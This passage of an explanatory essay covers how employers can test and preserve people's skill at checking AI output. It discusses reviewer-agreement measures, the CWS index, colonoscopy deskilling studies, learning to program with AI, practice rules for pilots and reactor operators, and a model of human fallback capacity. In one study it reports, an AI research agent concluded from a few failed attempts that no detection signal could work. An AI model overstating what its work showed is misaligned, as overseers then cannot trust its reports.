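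Perfect agreement would not prove that reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would agree with each other and still choose badly. If the city's planners all learned to use the river's average flow, an applicant who correctly objected to it would get a low mark. Cortes and Lawrence add that when mistakes are unavoidable, it may be better for reviewers to make different ones, because consistent mistakes can shut out a whole type of paper. An employer who hires only people who agree with the current reviewers loses that protection.

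*Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* describes a method that estimates each rater's competence from the raters' pooled answers, then gives more weight to the more competent raters. It illustrates the method with elbow X-rays. But if most of the raters make the same error, the method will overestimate their competence.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

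The city can also compare an applicant with herself, by having her score the same plans twice. A good judge should give different scores to different plans, and similar scores to the same plan on both occasions. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, combines these two requirements:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

In the usual version, for *k* cases that a judge scores *r* times each:

- **Discrimination** is the mean square between cases: r × Σ(case average − overall average)² / (k − 1).
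- **Inconsistency** is the mean square between repeated scores: Σ(score − case average)² / (k(r − 1)).

In this invented example, three applicants each score three plans twice, on a scale from 0 to 10. Plan A is sound, plan B has minor faults and plan C would flood the city, but the examiner doesn't know this.

| Applicant | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
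| Careful | 7, 9 | 4, 6 | 1, 3 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Erratic | 5, 9 | 3, 7 | 1, 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Prefers long reports | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 7, 8 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

The careful applicant's averages are 8, 5 and 2, and her overall average is 5. Her discrimination is 2 × (9 + 0 + 9) / 2 = 18. Each of her six scores is one point from the average for its plan, so her inconsistency is 6 / 3 = 2.

The third applicant gives higher scores to longer reports, and plan C happens to have the longest. She ranks the plans in exactly the wrong order, yet her index is four times that of the careful applicant. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that a high index is necessary but not sufficient for doing the task well.

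Weiss and colleagues tested the index on two tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target. Participants' rankings on the index correlated with their rankings on accuracy at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. The golf result is impressive because the calculation used only how far each ball travelled, not where the target was. But comparing each participant with the group's average answers worked better in both tasks, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. Weiss and colleagues conclude that consensus is a good substitute for correct answers when people do the task reasonably well, but the city doesn't know whether its reviewers meet that condition.

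The index is more useful for ruling people out. The erratic applicant's score of 1 means that her marks vary as much when she rereads a plan as when she moves to a different one, so they provide almost no information about the plans. The index can also track changes in performance. In a study of simulated air traffic control that Weiss and colleagues cite, it fell when controllers had more aircraft to handle, and it kept rising with training after the number of accidents had stopped falling.

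Showing reviewers the same case twice is practical when cases are short and numerous, as in grading or reading scans. An engineer who has spent two days on a 60-page flood plan will recognise it a month later, even with a new cover, and may repeat her earlier verdict.

### Using an answer before its publication

Sometimes a researcher does know the answer, because she has worked it out but not yet published it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used this situation to test AI agents. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data of a different kind. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to produce a paper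 worthy of the conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers clearly failed. The first scored 2 out of 6 and the second scored 1, and the graders rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. One grader objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. He had spent months on the same question, so he was well placed to see how much the agent had left untried. When the researchers repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures.

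A grader who knows the answer can still be biased. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected the choice of questions and the interpretation of the results. Detailed grading takes days of an expert's time, so the team studied only two papers.

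The study tested agents, but it shows what a test of reviewers would need. Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the human graders agreed. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues cannot say whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. A test of human reviewers must therefore include some good work. The original authors' paper might serve if the reviewers have not seen it.

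The AI reviewer also raised many of the human graders' main criticisms, but it listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the criticisms as equally serious. An examiner should therefore ask reviewers which faults matter most, as well as how many they can find.

The city could try this if a neighbouring port had finished a long flood study but not yet released it. An AI system would write a plan for the port, the applicants would review the plan, and the study's engineers would mark the reviews. Once the port published its study, the city would need a new case, since later applicants might have read it. The engineers might also mistake their own preferred design for the only right answer. The method also requires a problem that somebody has already solved, and the city may need its reviewer most for unsolved problems.

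### Waiting for the outcome

A reviewer's record might seem the fairest test of all. Whether she has had any chance to build good judgment, and the city any chance to check it, depends on the kind of work. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), brought together two research traditions that had often seemed opposed. Daniel Kahneman studied biases in judgment, while Gary Klein, who helped develop the critical decision method, studied how experienced people make decisions at work. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

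- The environment must be predictable enough to contain regularities that a person could learn.
- The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Medicine and firefighting are fairly predictable in this sense, while the long-term course of politics is not. An environment can be predictable without being certain. Good poker players often lose hands, but the best moves still improve their chances. Confidence and years of service are not among the conditions. A planner can approve flood defences for thirty years without getting any feedback on how they performed.

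The same conditions largely determine where an employer can use outcomes as a test. If a radiologist misses a bleed, the patient's later scans may reveal it within days. The bank's records can show a double refund the next morning. By contrast, recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how their choices turn out, as *Expertise* notes, and judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions. Outcomes are even less useful for testing the flood reviewer. If she approves a barrier that is too low for a storm with a 1-in-200 chance of occurring each year, there is a 90% chance that no such storm will come in the next twenty years, so her mistake may not show up before she retires.

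Outcomes are also usually missing for whatever the reviewer rejected. If she turns down a barrier, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. Research papers are an exception, because rejected ones often appear elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and counted their citations about seven years later. The correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.22 for those papers and 0.05 for the accepted ones, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the conference identified poor papers well but had trouble identifying good ones.

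That conclusion may be too harsh. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Also, an outcome is a fair test only if it measures what the reviewers had to judge, and they were mainly scoring quality, while citations measure influence.

The city can get faster feedback by asking the applicants to predict something it can soon check, such as how high the river will rise in the next storm. Good predictions would be evidence that an applicant understands the river, but they would not show that she would notice a missing option such as higher quay walls.

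### Which tests to combine

Since these tests fail in different ways, an employer can use one to catch what another misses. The applicant who prefers long reports scores very well on the CWS index, but would probably approve a long report with a planted error in the river flow. Planners who all use the average flow agree with one another, but they may all turn out to be wrong in the next storm. The best combination of tests depends on how often similar cases recur, how soon the results are known and whether anyone else has solved the problem.

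| Kind of task | Tests to combine | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar faults and quick results, such as refund code or CT scans | Planted errors based on past failures; later outcomes | A new kind of fault, until it does harm |
| Many similar cases that call for judgment, such as grading or choosing job applicants | Repeated cases; two independent panels, with a discussion of each disagreement | A bias that all the judges share |
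| Original research | Unpublished answers, with good work mixed in; a second group of experts | An error on a question nobody has answered |
| Single plans with distant results, such as the flood barrier | Planted errors in the calculations; an unpublished study from elsewhere; short-term predictions | A missing option, or a plan that answers the wrong question |

An employer usually learns more from a poor result than from a good one. An applicant who has plenty of time and still accepts the average river flow lacks a skill the job requires. One who passes every test has shown only that she can find the kinds of fault the examiners already knew about, at the difficulty they chose.

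No combination of these methods can show that she would catch a fault no expert has yet recognised. Nobody can plant such a fault, her colleagues will miss it too, the unpublished study may contain the same fault, and the damage may take decades to appear. We also cannot use a test to mark her answer on the 300 homes outside the barrier, because that is a matter for the council.

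## Studies of how long checking skill lasts without practice

An engineer who passes the city's tests this year may fail them in three years if AI does most of the analysis in between, so the city needs to know how long her skill will last and what practice would preserve it.

A study also needs to distinguish losing a skill from never acquiring it. Suppose two developers at an online shop both miss a planted double payment. One wrote payment code for ten years but has only approved AI-written code for the last three. The other joined a year ago and has never worked without AI. The first may need only a short refresher, while the second has to learn the skill from scratch. Both could get the same test score, so the shop can tell them apart only if it knows what each could do before.

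Researchers measure skill loss by testing trained people before and after a period with less practice. They measure skill acquisition by having people learn something new with or without AI and comparing the results. Most of this research tests whether people can do a task themselves, and very little tests whether they can find faults in a machine's work.

### Pilots' hands and pilots' thinking

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which found that skills fade with disuse, and fade faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. Checking a payment function or a flood plan is a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so reviewers' skills probably fade faster than physical skills do. But the finding doesn't show when the city should hold its next test. Gan and Gan also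 cite research by Vlasblom and colleagues (2020) on safety-critical professions, where retention depends on initial training, later practice or refreshers, and the complexity of the task.

In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues (2014), airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as working out where the aircraft is and what to do next. The tests measured how well pilots flew the aircraft themselves, not how well they checked the autopilot. Still, a pilot who can no longer follow what the aircraft is doing would probably also be slow to notice an autopilot error.

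Long experience doesn't seem to protect pilots much from losing manual flying skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested how accurately 126 randomly selected airline pilots could fly a precision approach to a runway by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. A simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked manual handling to recent flying.

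Neither study shows that practice caused the difference, because nobody assigned pilots to fly more or less. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may do it more often and be better at it. Even so, the results give the city good reason to ask an applicant how many flood plans she has analysed herself in the past year, as well as how long she has been an engineer.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

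The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, as part of a trial of AI in cancer screening. The researchers looked back at examinations from the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each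 centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to the tool. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, tool switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, tool switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without the tool fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. It fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors whose individual results the researchers could compare.

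However, the detection rate may have fallen because fewer of the later patients had adenomas, rather than because doctors had become worse at finding them. Suppose 40% of the earlier patients had an adenoma and the doctors found one in 71% of those patients, which gives the original rate of 28.4%. If only 32% of the later patients had one, the rate would have fallen to about 23% with no change in the doctors' skill. Budzyń and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But they split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

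The doctors' working conditions had changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Part of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to fall back towards the average. The centre with the highest detection rate before AI, 39.7%, had the largest fall.

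In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with AI than before they first used it, though this difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI, as would a loss of skill too large for the tool to make up for.

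Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. In the second period, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and the number of unaided examinations had fallen by less than a fifth. Experts with decades of experience would hardly forget how to recognise an adenoma with that much practice. If the tool did affect them, they more likely became less attentive when working without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them.

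The study measured execution, since the doctors were finding adenomas without the tool. Noticing a growth that the tool has failed to mark takes much the same ability. But Budzyń and colleagues did not report how often doctors caught the tool's misses or dismissed its false alarms, which would measure verification directly.

### Replies and later studies

In a letter responding to the study and sharing its title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have reallocated their skills. A doctor who can count on AI to point out growths may put less effort into scanning each image and more into exposing every part of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when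 the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect was real.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

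| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI and seemed to keep some of the gain. But their patients were older in the last phase, and the lasting gain almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for such differences. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase. Three of them found polyps more often at the end than at the beginning, and three found them less often.

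Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of attention might therefore fade once people stop relying on the tool. The studies also counted different things. In the Polish data, the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, which suggests that doctors may have missed mainly smaller or less serious growths. The Norwegian measure excludes the smallest polyps, so it might not have captured the same effect.

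The Norwegian trial also had too few doctors to rule out a substantial loss. Its margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish drop.

Okumura and colleagues found no loss either in a three-year study at one Japanese centre. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Unlike in Norway, AI remained in use for other patients throughout, so this result counts against the idea that doctors generally become careless when they alternate between working with and without AI. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small harmful effect. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,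 notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

The evidence for a lasting loss among experienced doctors is therefore weak. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", a stronger claim than these studies support. They cite research on automation and AI use in many fields, but present no new measurements of oversight ability over time.

### Learning a programming library with AI

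The evidence on how people acquire skills is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who learns with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant, which could write complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

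The quiz covered three skills: finding and diagnosing errors, reading code, and understanding the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out writing code to avoid marking people down for syntax errors, which an AI system or a web search can easily fix. They chose the question types with the supervision of AI-written code in mind, so the quiz comes closer to measuring verification skill than the studies of pilots and doctors do. In the questions about errors, however, participants knew there was an error to find.

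The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large, with the average AI user scoring below roughly three-quarters of the people who worked without AI. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

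The gap was largest on questions about errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Both groups had read code during the tasks, but the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is how that group learned more. They had not originally planned to break the results down by skill, so this finding needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, it is worrying for the refund review, which depends on working out how code can fail.

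Screen recordings showed that people in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 4 | Had AI write all the code | Below 40% |
| Growing reliance | 4 | Began with a question or two, then delegated everything | Below 40% |
| Repeated AI debugging | 4 | Kept asking AI to find or fix errors | Below 40% |
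| Generation, then questions | 2 | Had AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood it | 65% or more |
| Code with explanations | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 65% or more |
| Conceptual questions only | 7 | Asked how the library worked, then wrote and fixed the code themselves | 65% or more |

The people who asked only conceptual questions were also the second fastest of the six groups, so learning did not always take much time. The two people who generated code first and asked questions about it afterwards worked almost exactly like the delegators until the code was finished. A company that wants its new developers to learn might therefore let AI write the code, as long as the developers then have to explain it.

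But participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, and each group was very small. People who ask how a library works may be better learners whatever tools they have. To test whether asking for explanations makes the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for explanations or only for code.

The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had learned but not how long they would remember it. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which may have encouraged delegating to the AI. A new employee who expects to use the library for years has more reason to understand it than they did. But Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because people using an agent don't have to think about how to phrase each question.

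### When AI helps people learn

Some experiments have found that AI improves learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of this research, describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and they kept most of that gain a week later. The participants who benefited most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

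The same overview reports a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but harmed their later work without it. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In both cases, as with the programmers, people chose how to use the AI. Still, the same habits went with learning in experiments with opposite overall results. An employer who reads only one of those overall results could wrongly conclude that AI always helps or always harms beginners.

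Beginners in medicine may also benefit from AI during training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. Because there were only six doctors and they were not randomly assigned, the difference could easily come from the doctors themselves. A tool that marks growths may be more like a hint than a finished solution, because it shows trainees where to look but they still have to examine the bowel.

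### Confidence in one's own checking

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) tracked how confident students and staff at a German technical university were in their ability to verify AI answers. They ran three waves of surveys over about six months, each with four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Participants who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

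Hümmer and colleagues report that the share of participants who used AI every day rose from 52% in the first wave to 96% in the third. Participants' confidence that they could prove an answer fell to 68% in the third wave. On the hardest problem, only 48% of answers were right, and participants' belief in the solutions exceeded the solutions' accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

Hümmer and colleagues' findings don't show that anyone's checking skill declined. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, so at least 15 people in the second wave were new, and at least 13 of the 36 did not take part in the third. If the more confident people dropped out, average confidence would fall even if no individual's confidence changed. The researchers ran no statistical tests, had no comparison group without AI, and describe their findings as exploratory.

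Participants only said whether they could prove an answer, which is one part of verification. The accuracy figures come from the answers they submitted, often with AI help. Neither measure shows whether they could tell a correct solution from a faulty one, a skill that planted errors would have tested. The gap between belief and accuracy is still a useful warning to employers who plan to ask reviewers whether they feel able to check AI's work.

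### Simulation and practice without AI

Employers can use deliberate practice to replace some of the practice that AI takes away. In deliberate practice, people repeat exercises aimed at a particular skill and get feedback on each attempt. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. This finding concerns learning a skill, and people may still need to repeat the training to keep it. Gan and Gan add that designed exercises may not cover the full range of cases that people meet in routine work.

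The refund reviewer could practise on a few faulty functions every month and find out straight away which faults she had missed. Ordinary reviewing gives her much less practice. If one change in 100 contains a serious fault and she reviews ten changes a week, she gets one with a serious fault about every ten weeks, and she may never find out if she misses it. The exercises should cover different kinds of fault, or she will only get better at finding repeated refunds.

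Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend switching the AI off from time to time, in routine work or in simulation, and want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. The Polish results suggest that periods without AI may not be enough, because those doctors' detection rate fell in the examinations they did without the tool, even though these were nearly half of their total. Unaided work should help if the problem is lack of practice, but if doctors pay less attention when the tool is off, they may need feedback on their unaided results, which is a good reason to record the two rates separately.

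Switching AI off can also harm patients. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and does 100 of them without AI for practice. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, as in the randomised trials, doctors will miss adenomas in about eight patients a year that they would have found with AI. For doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who did no better with AI, the number would be close to zero. Doctors can avoid this harm by practising on a simulator, or by examining a recorded procedure before they see the tool's marks.

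### Rules that require recent practice

Some regulators don't leave practice to the employer. The NRC's review model sets no interval for retraining, but the licensing rules for US reactor operators do. Gan and Gan set out the requirements of two federal regulations, 10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59:

- To keep an active licence, an operator must perform the job on at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in every calendar quarter.
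- An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before returning.
- Every licence holder must pass an operating test each year.
- Retraining includes yearly practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

An operator could spend all seven required 8-hour shifts each quarter watching a plant that runs perfectly, which would keep her familiar with the control room but give her no practice in diagnosing a leak. The simulated events provide that practice, and the annual test checks whether she can still respond. An employer who only required each reviewer to approve a certain number of AI outputs every quarter would be copying the shift rule, which is the least useful part.

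Under 14 CFR 121.439, airline pilots may fly a type of aircraft only if they have made at least three take-offs and three landings in that type in the previous 90 days. This requirement is easy to check, but pilots can meet it while automation does most of the flying in between, so it doesn't guarantee practice in the cognitive skills that Casner and colleagues found were more likely to fade.

Neither set of rules comes with evidence for its particular numbers. Gan and Gan cite no study comparing operators who work seven shifts a quarter with those who work four, or pilots who make three landings with those who make ten. The research supports requiring recent practice much better than it supports any particular minimum.

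Regulators also need to know whether the practice is happening. In 2013, the FAA noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights. In 2016, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation audited the agency and found that it had no process for ensuring that pilots who were trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA was also poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

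An employer who records only how many AI outputs each reviewer approves is in the same position. A more useful log would show how many cases each reviewer judged before seeing the AI's answer, how many planted faults she met, and how many faulty and sound outputs she flagged. Even then, small counts can mislead. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of planted faults and meets ten each quarter. She will catch six or fewer in about one quarter out of eight, even if her skill hasn't changed. To detect a real decline, the employer would have to combine several quarters or look at the whole team. Budzyń and colleagues likewise warn that they had too few examinations per doctor to judge individuals reliably.

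## Models of how much checking skill to keep

US rules require pilots and reactor operators to practise a minimum amount, but they don't derive that minimum from how well people must perform. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation first decides what share of errors its staff must catch when an automated checker fails, then calculates how much skill it must have beforehand.

Suppose the online shop's reviewers use an automated checker that scans every AI-written change for payment faults. Sometimes the checker goes down, or the code changes so much that the checker no longer covers it. The shop keeps releasing changes, so its reviewers have to find the faults without the checker until it works again or better-trained people arrive.

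### How evidence adds up

As in the CT example, Gan and Gan measure detection with the sensitivity index d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). A reviewer who flags 50% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645.

The model treats each source of evidence as a noisy reading of how faulty a change looks. The index d′ is the gap between the average readings for faulty and sound changes, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. When someone combines independent readings optimally, their precisions (1 divided by the variance of the noise) add. Since precision is proportional to the square of d′, the squares add too. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 and a checker with a d′ of 4 would together have a d′ of 5, because 9 + 16 = 25.

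The model has three sources:

d′² = baseline + human capability + automated checker

The baseline is what people without special training can detect, for example from elementary tests. Gan and Gan set it at 0.25. In one of their examples, human capability adds 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25, for a total d′² of 8.96, and the organisation catches 91.1% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Without the checker, d′² drops to 2.71 and the organisation catches 50%.

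### Working out the reserve

Suppose the shop wants its reviewers to catch 90% of payment faults without the checker, and can tolerate false alarms on 5% of sound changes. z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The unrounded values give a required d′ of 2.926, which squared is 8.56. Subtracting the baseline leaves a required human capability of 8.31, about 3.4 times what the organisation in the example has.

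The shop needs still more capability if skill fades before new training takes effect. Suppose capability falls by 10% each period, and new training starts to help four periods after the checker fails. The existing reviewers then have to cover the first four periods themselves. If they start at 8.31, they are down to 6.06 by the fourth period and catch only about 81% of faults. To have 8.31 left by then, they must start with 8.31 / 0.9³, or 11.4, which is 1.372 times as much. At a loss of 15% per period, the multiplier would be 1.63.

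Gan and Gan argue that a promise to retrain people doesn't improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect. The shop needs a smaller reserve if trainees are already due to qualify or if the interruption is short. The calculation assumes that checking by hand during the interruption doesn't restore any skill in time.

The shop could also accept false alarms on 20% of correct changes during an interruption, which would lower the capability it needs to catch 90% of faults from 8.31 to 4.26. Other options are to use a second checker or to stop releasing payment changes until the first checker works again. If the shop can safely wait, it may need no human reserve.

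### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Extra human skill is worth less when the checker already catches nearly everything. With Gan and Gan's weakest checker, raising human capability from 1 to 2 increases the share of errors caught from 59% to 68%. With their strongest, the share rises from 99.4% to 99.6%. If the checker has failed, the same improvement in human capability raises the share from 30% to 44%. In the model, an organisation weighs all these benefits against the cost of practice and training. It therefore invests less in skill when it has a better checker, however common or costly checker failures are, unless it was already investing nothing.

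Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in their checkers. This is how they perform when the checker fails after a long period of working well:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human capability | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
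| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

All these figures are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, including a 15% loss of capability per period and a checker that is unavailable 20% of the time in the long run. The table shows that a better checker *can* leave an organisation worse prepared, but not how often this happens or how large the drop would be in a real company.

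In the simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker misses only 8.8% of its errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. The higher rate doesn't reflect carelessness, because the simulation makes the organisation bear the full cost of its errors. A manager who wants the lowest average loss would choose this organisation's arrangement, while a regulator who wants at least half of all errors caught at any time would reject it. Meeting that minimum would raise the organisation's costs by about 15% but would not raise costs for the other two.

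The result depends on people adding information while the checker works. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm in which workers' skill matters to production mainly as a fallback for when the AI fails. It separates the AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). The firm needs its fallback less often if the AI becomes more reliable, but not if it becomes more capable. The shop's reviewers fit Gan and Gan's model if they read every change alongside the checker, but are closer to Singh and colleagues' model if they read code only when the checker is down.

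Singh and colleagues also ask which workers a firm will give practice to. If workers can't leave, the firm concentrates practice on the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If workers can leave, it may concentrate practice on the most skilled, because they value jobs that build their skills further. A firm could therefore give its experts practice to stop them from leaving, and its juniors would learn little.

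### Measuring the quantities

Gan and Gan propose estimating the model's quantities with detection tests. For the shop, the procedure would be:

1. Name the faults that reviewers must catch and the evidence they would still have without the checker.
2. Give reviewers new cases with known answers, both with and without the checker. Test people without the special training as well, to find the baseline.
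3. Score the checker alone on the same cases.
4. Repeat the tests over time, and record how much practice and training each reviewer has had.
5. Find out from training records how long new reviewers take to become competent.

If the model is right, d′² for reviewers with the checker should equal their unaided d′² plus the checker's own. A lower result means the reviewers' and checker's information overlaps or reviewers aren't making full use of the checker, perhaps because they defer to it when they know better. A higher result suggests people and checker complement each other. Retesting the checker on current work can reveal that it has become less accurate before anyone declares a failure.

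These tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error is about 0.25 for d′ and 0.8 for d′² at the middle organisation's performance level. That is precise enough to distinguish its unaided d′² of 2.71 from the 8.56 it would need to catch 90% of errors. But if nobody practises, its d′² falls by only 0.37 in one period, which is far too little for the test to detect. For a loss of that size to be twice its standard error, each of two tests would need roughly 4,000 faulty and 4,000 sound cases. The organisation would have to wait longer between tests or pool the results of many reviewers.

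Random error in the scores also makes skill seem to fade faster than it does, because a reviewer who was lucky on one test will probably do worse on the next. Gan and Gan correct for this by scoring each test in two independent halves and using one half to adjust for the noise in the other.

They also propose a longitudinal study to test whether better checkers weaken people's skills. In this stepped-wedge design, researchers would measure every team's skill, then introduce a checker to the teams in random order until all of them had it. At intervals, they would test the teams without the checker. They could also randomly assign extra training to see whether it makes up for lost practice. Unlike the Polish colonoscopy study, this design could separate the checker's effect from other changes over the same period. If unaided skill held steady despite less practice, or cheap training preserved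 it, the danger in the simulation would be much smaller for that task.

### Doing the work as training for checking it

In the reserve model, an organisation can buy training. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), Li Gan, one of the model's two authors, asks where skilled checkers come from. Gan distinguishes execution, which produces a first version of an output, from evaluation, which judges whether it is correct and fit for use. Gan used a language model to score 19,265 task statements from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, on a scale from 0 (pure evaluation) to 100 (pure execution), without showing it the occupation titles.

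Entering patient data, for example, scores 95, and inspecting welds against a specification scores 12. Complex heart surgery scores 90, so execution isn't always routine. Four people independently scored 200 of the statements, and the model's scores correlated at 0.81 with their average. Any two of them differed by about 24 points on average, so the scores are better for comparing occupations than for classifying a single task.

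The scores describe the content of work, not anyone's skill. Gan counts diagnosis as evaluation, so a radiologist who reads an unmarked scan is evaluating, even though an AI tool might otherwise do that job. Handing this "evaluation" to the tool could remove the practice that prepares her to check the tool.

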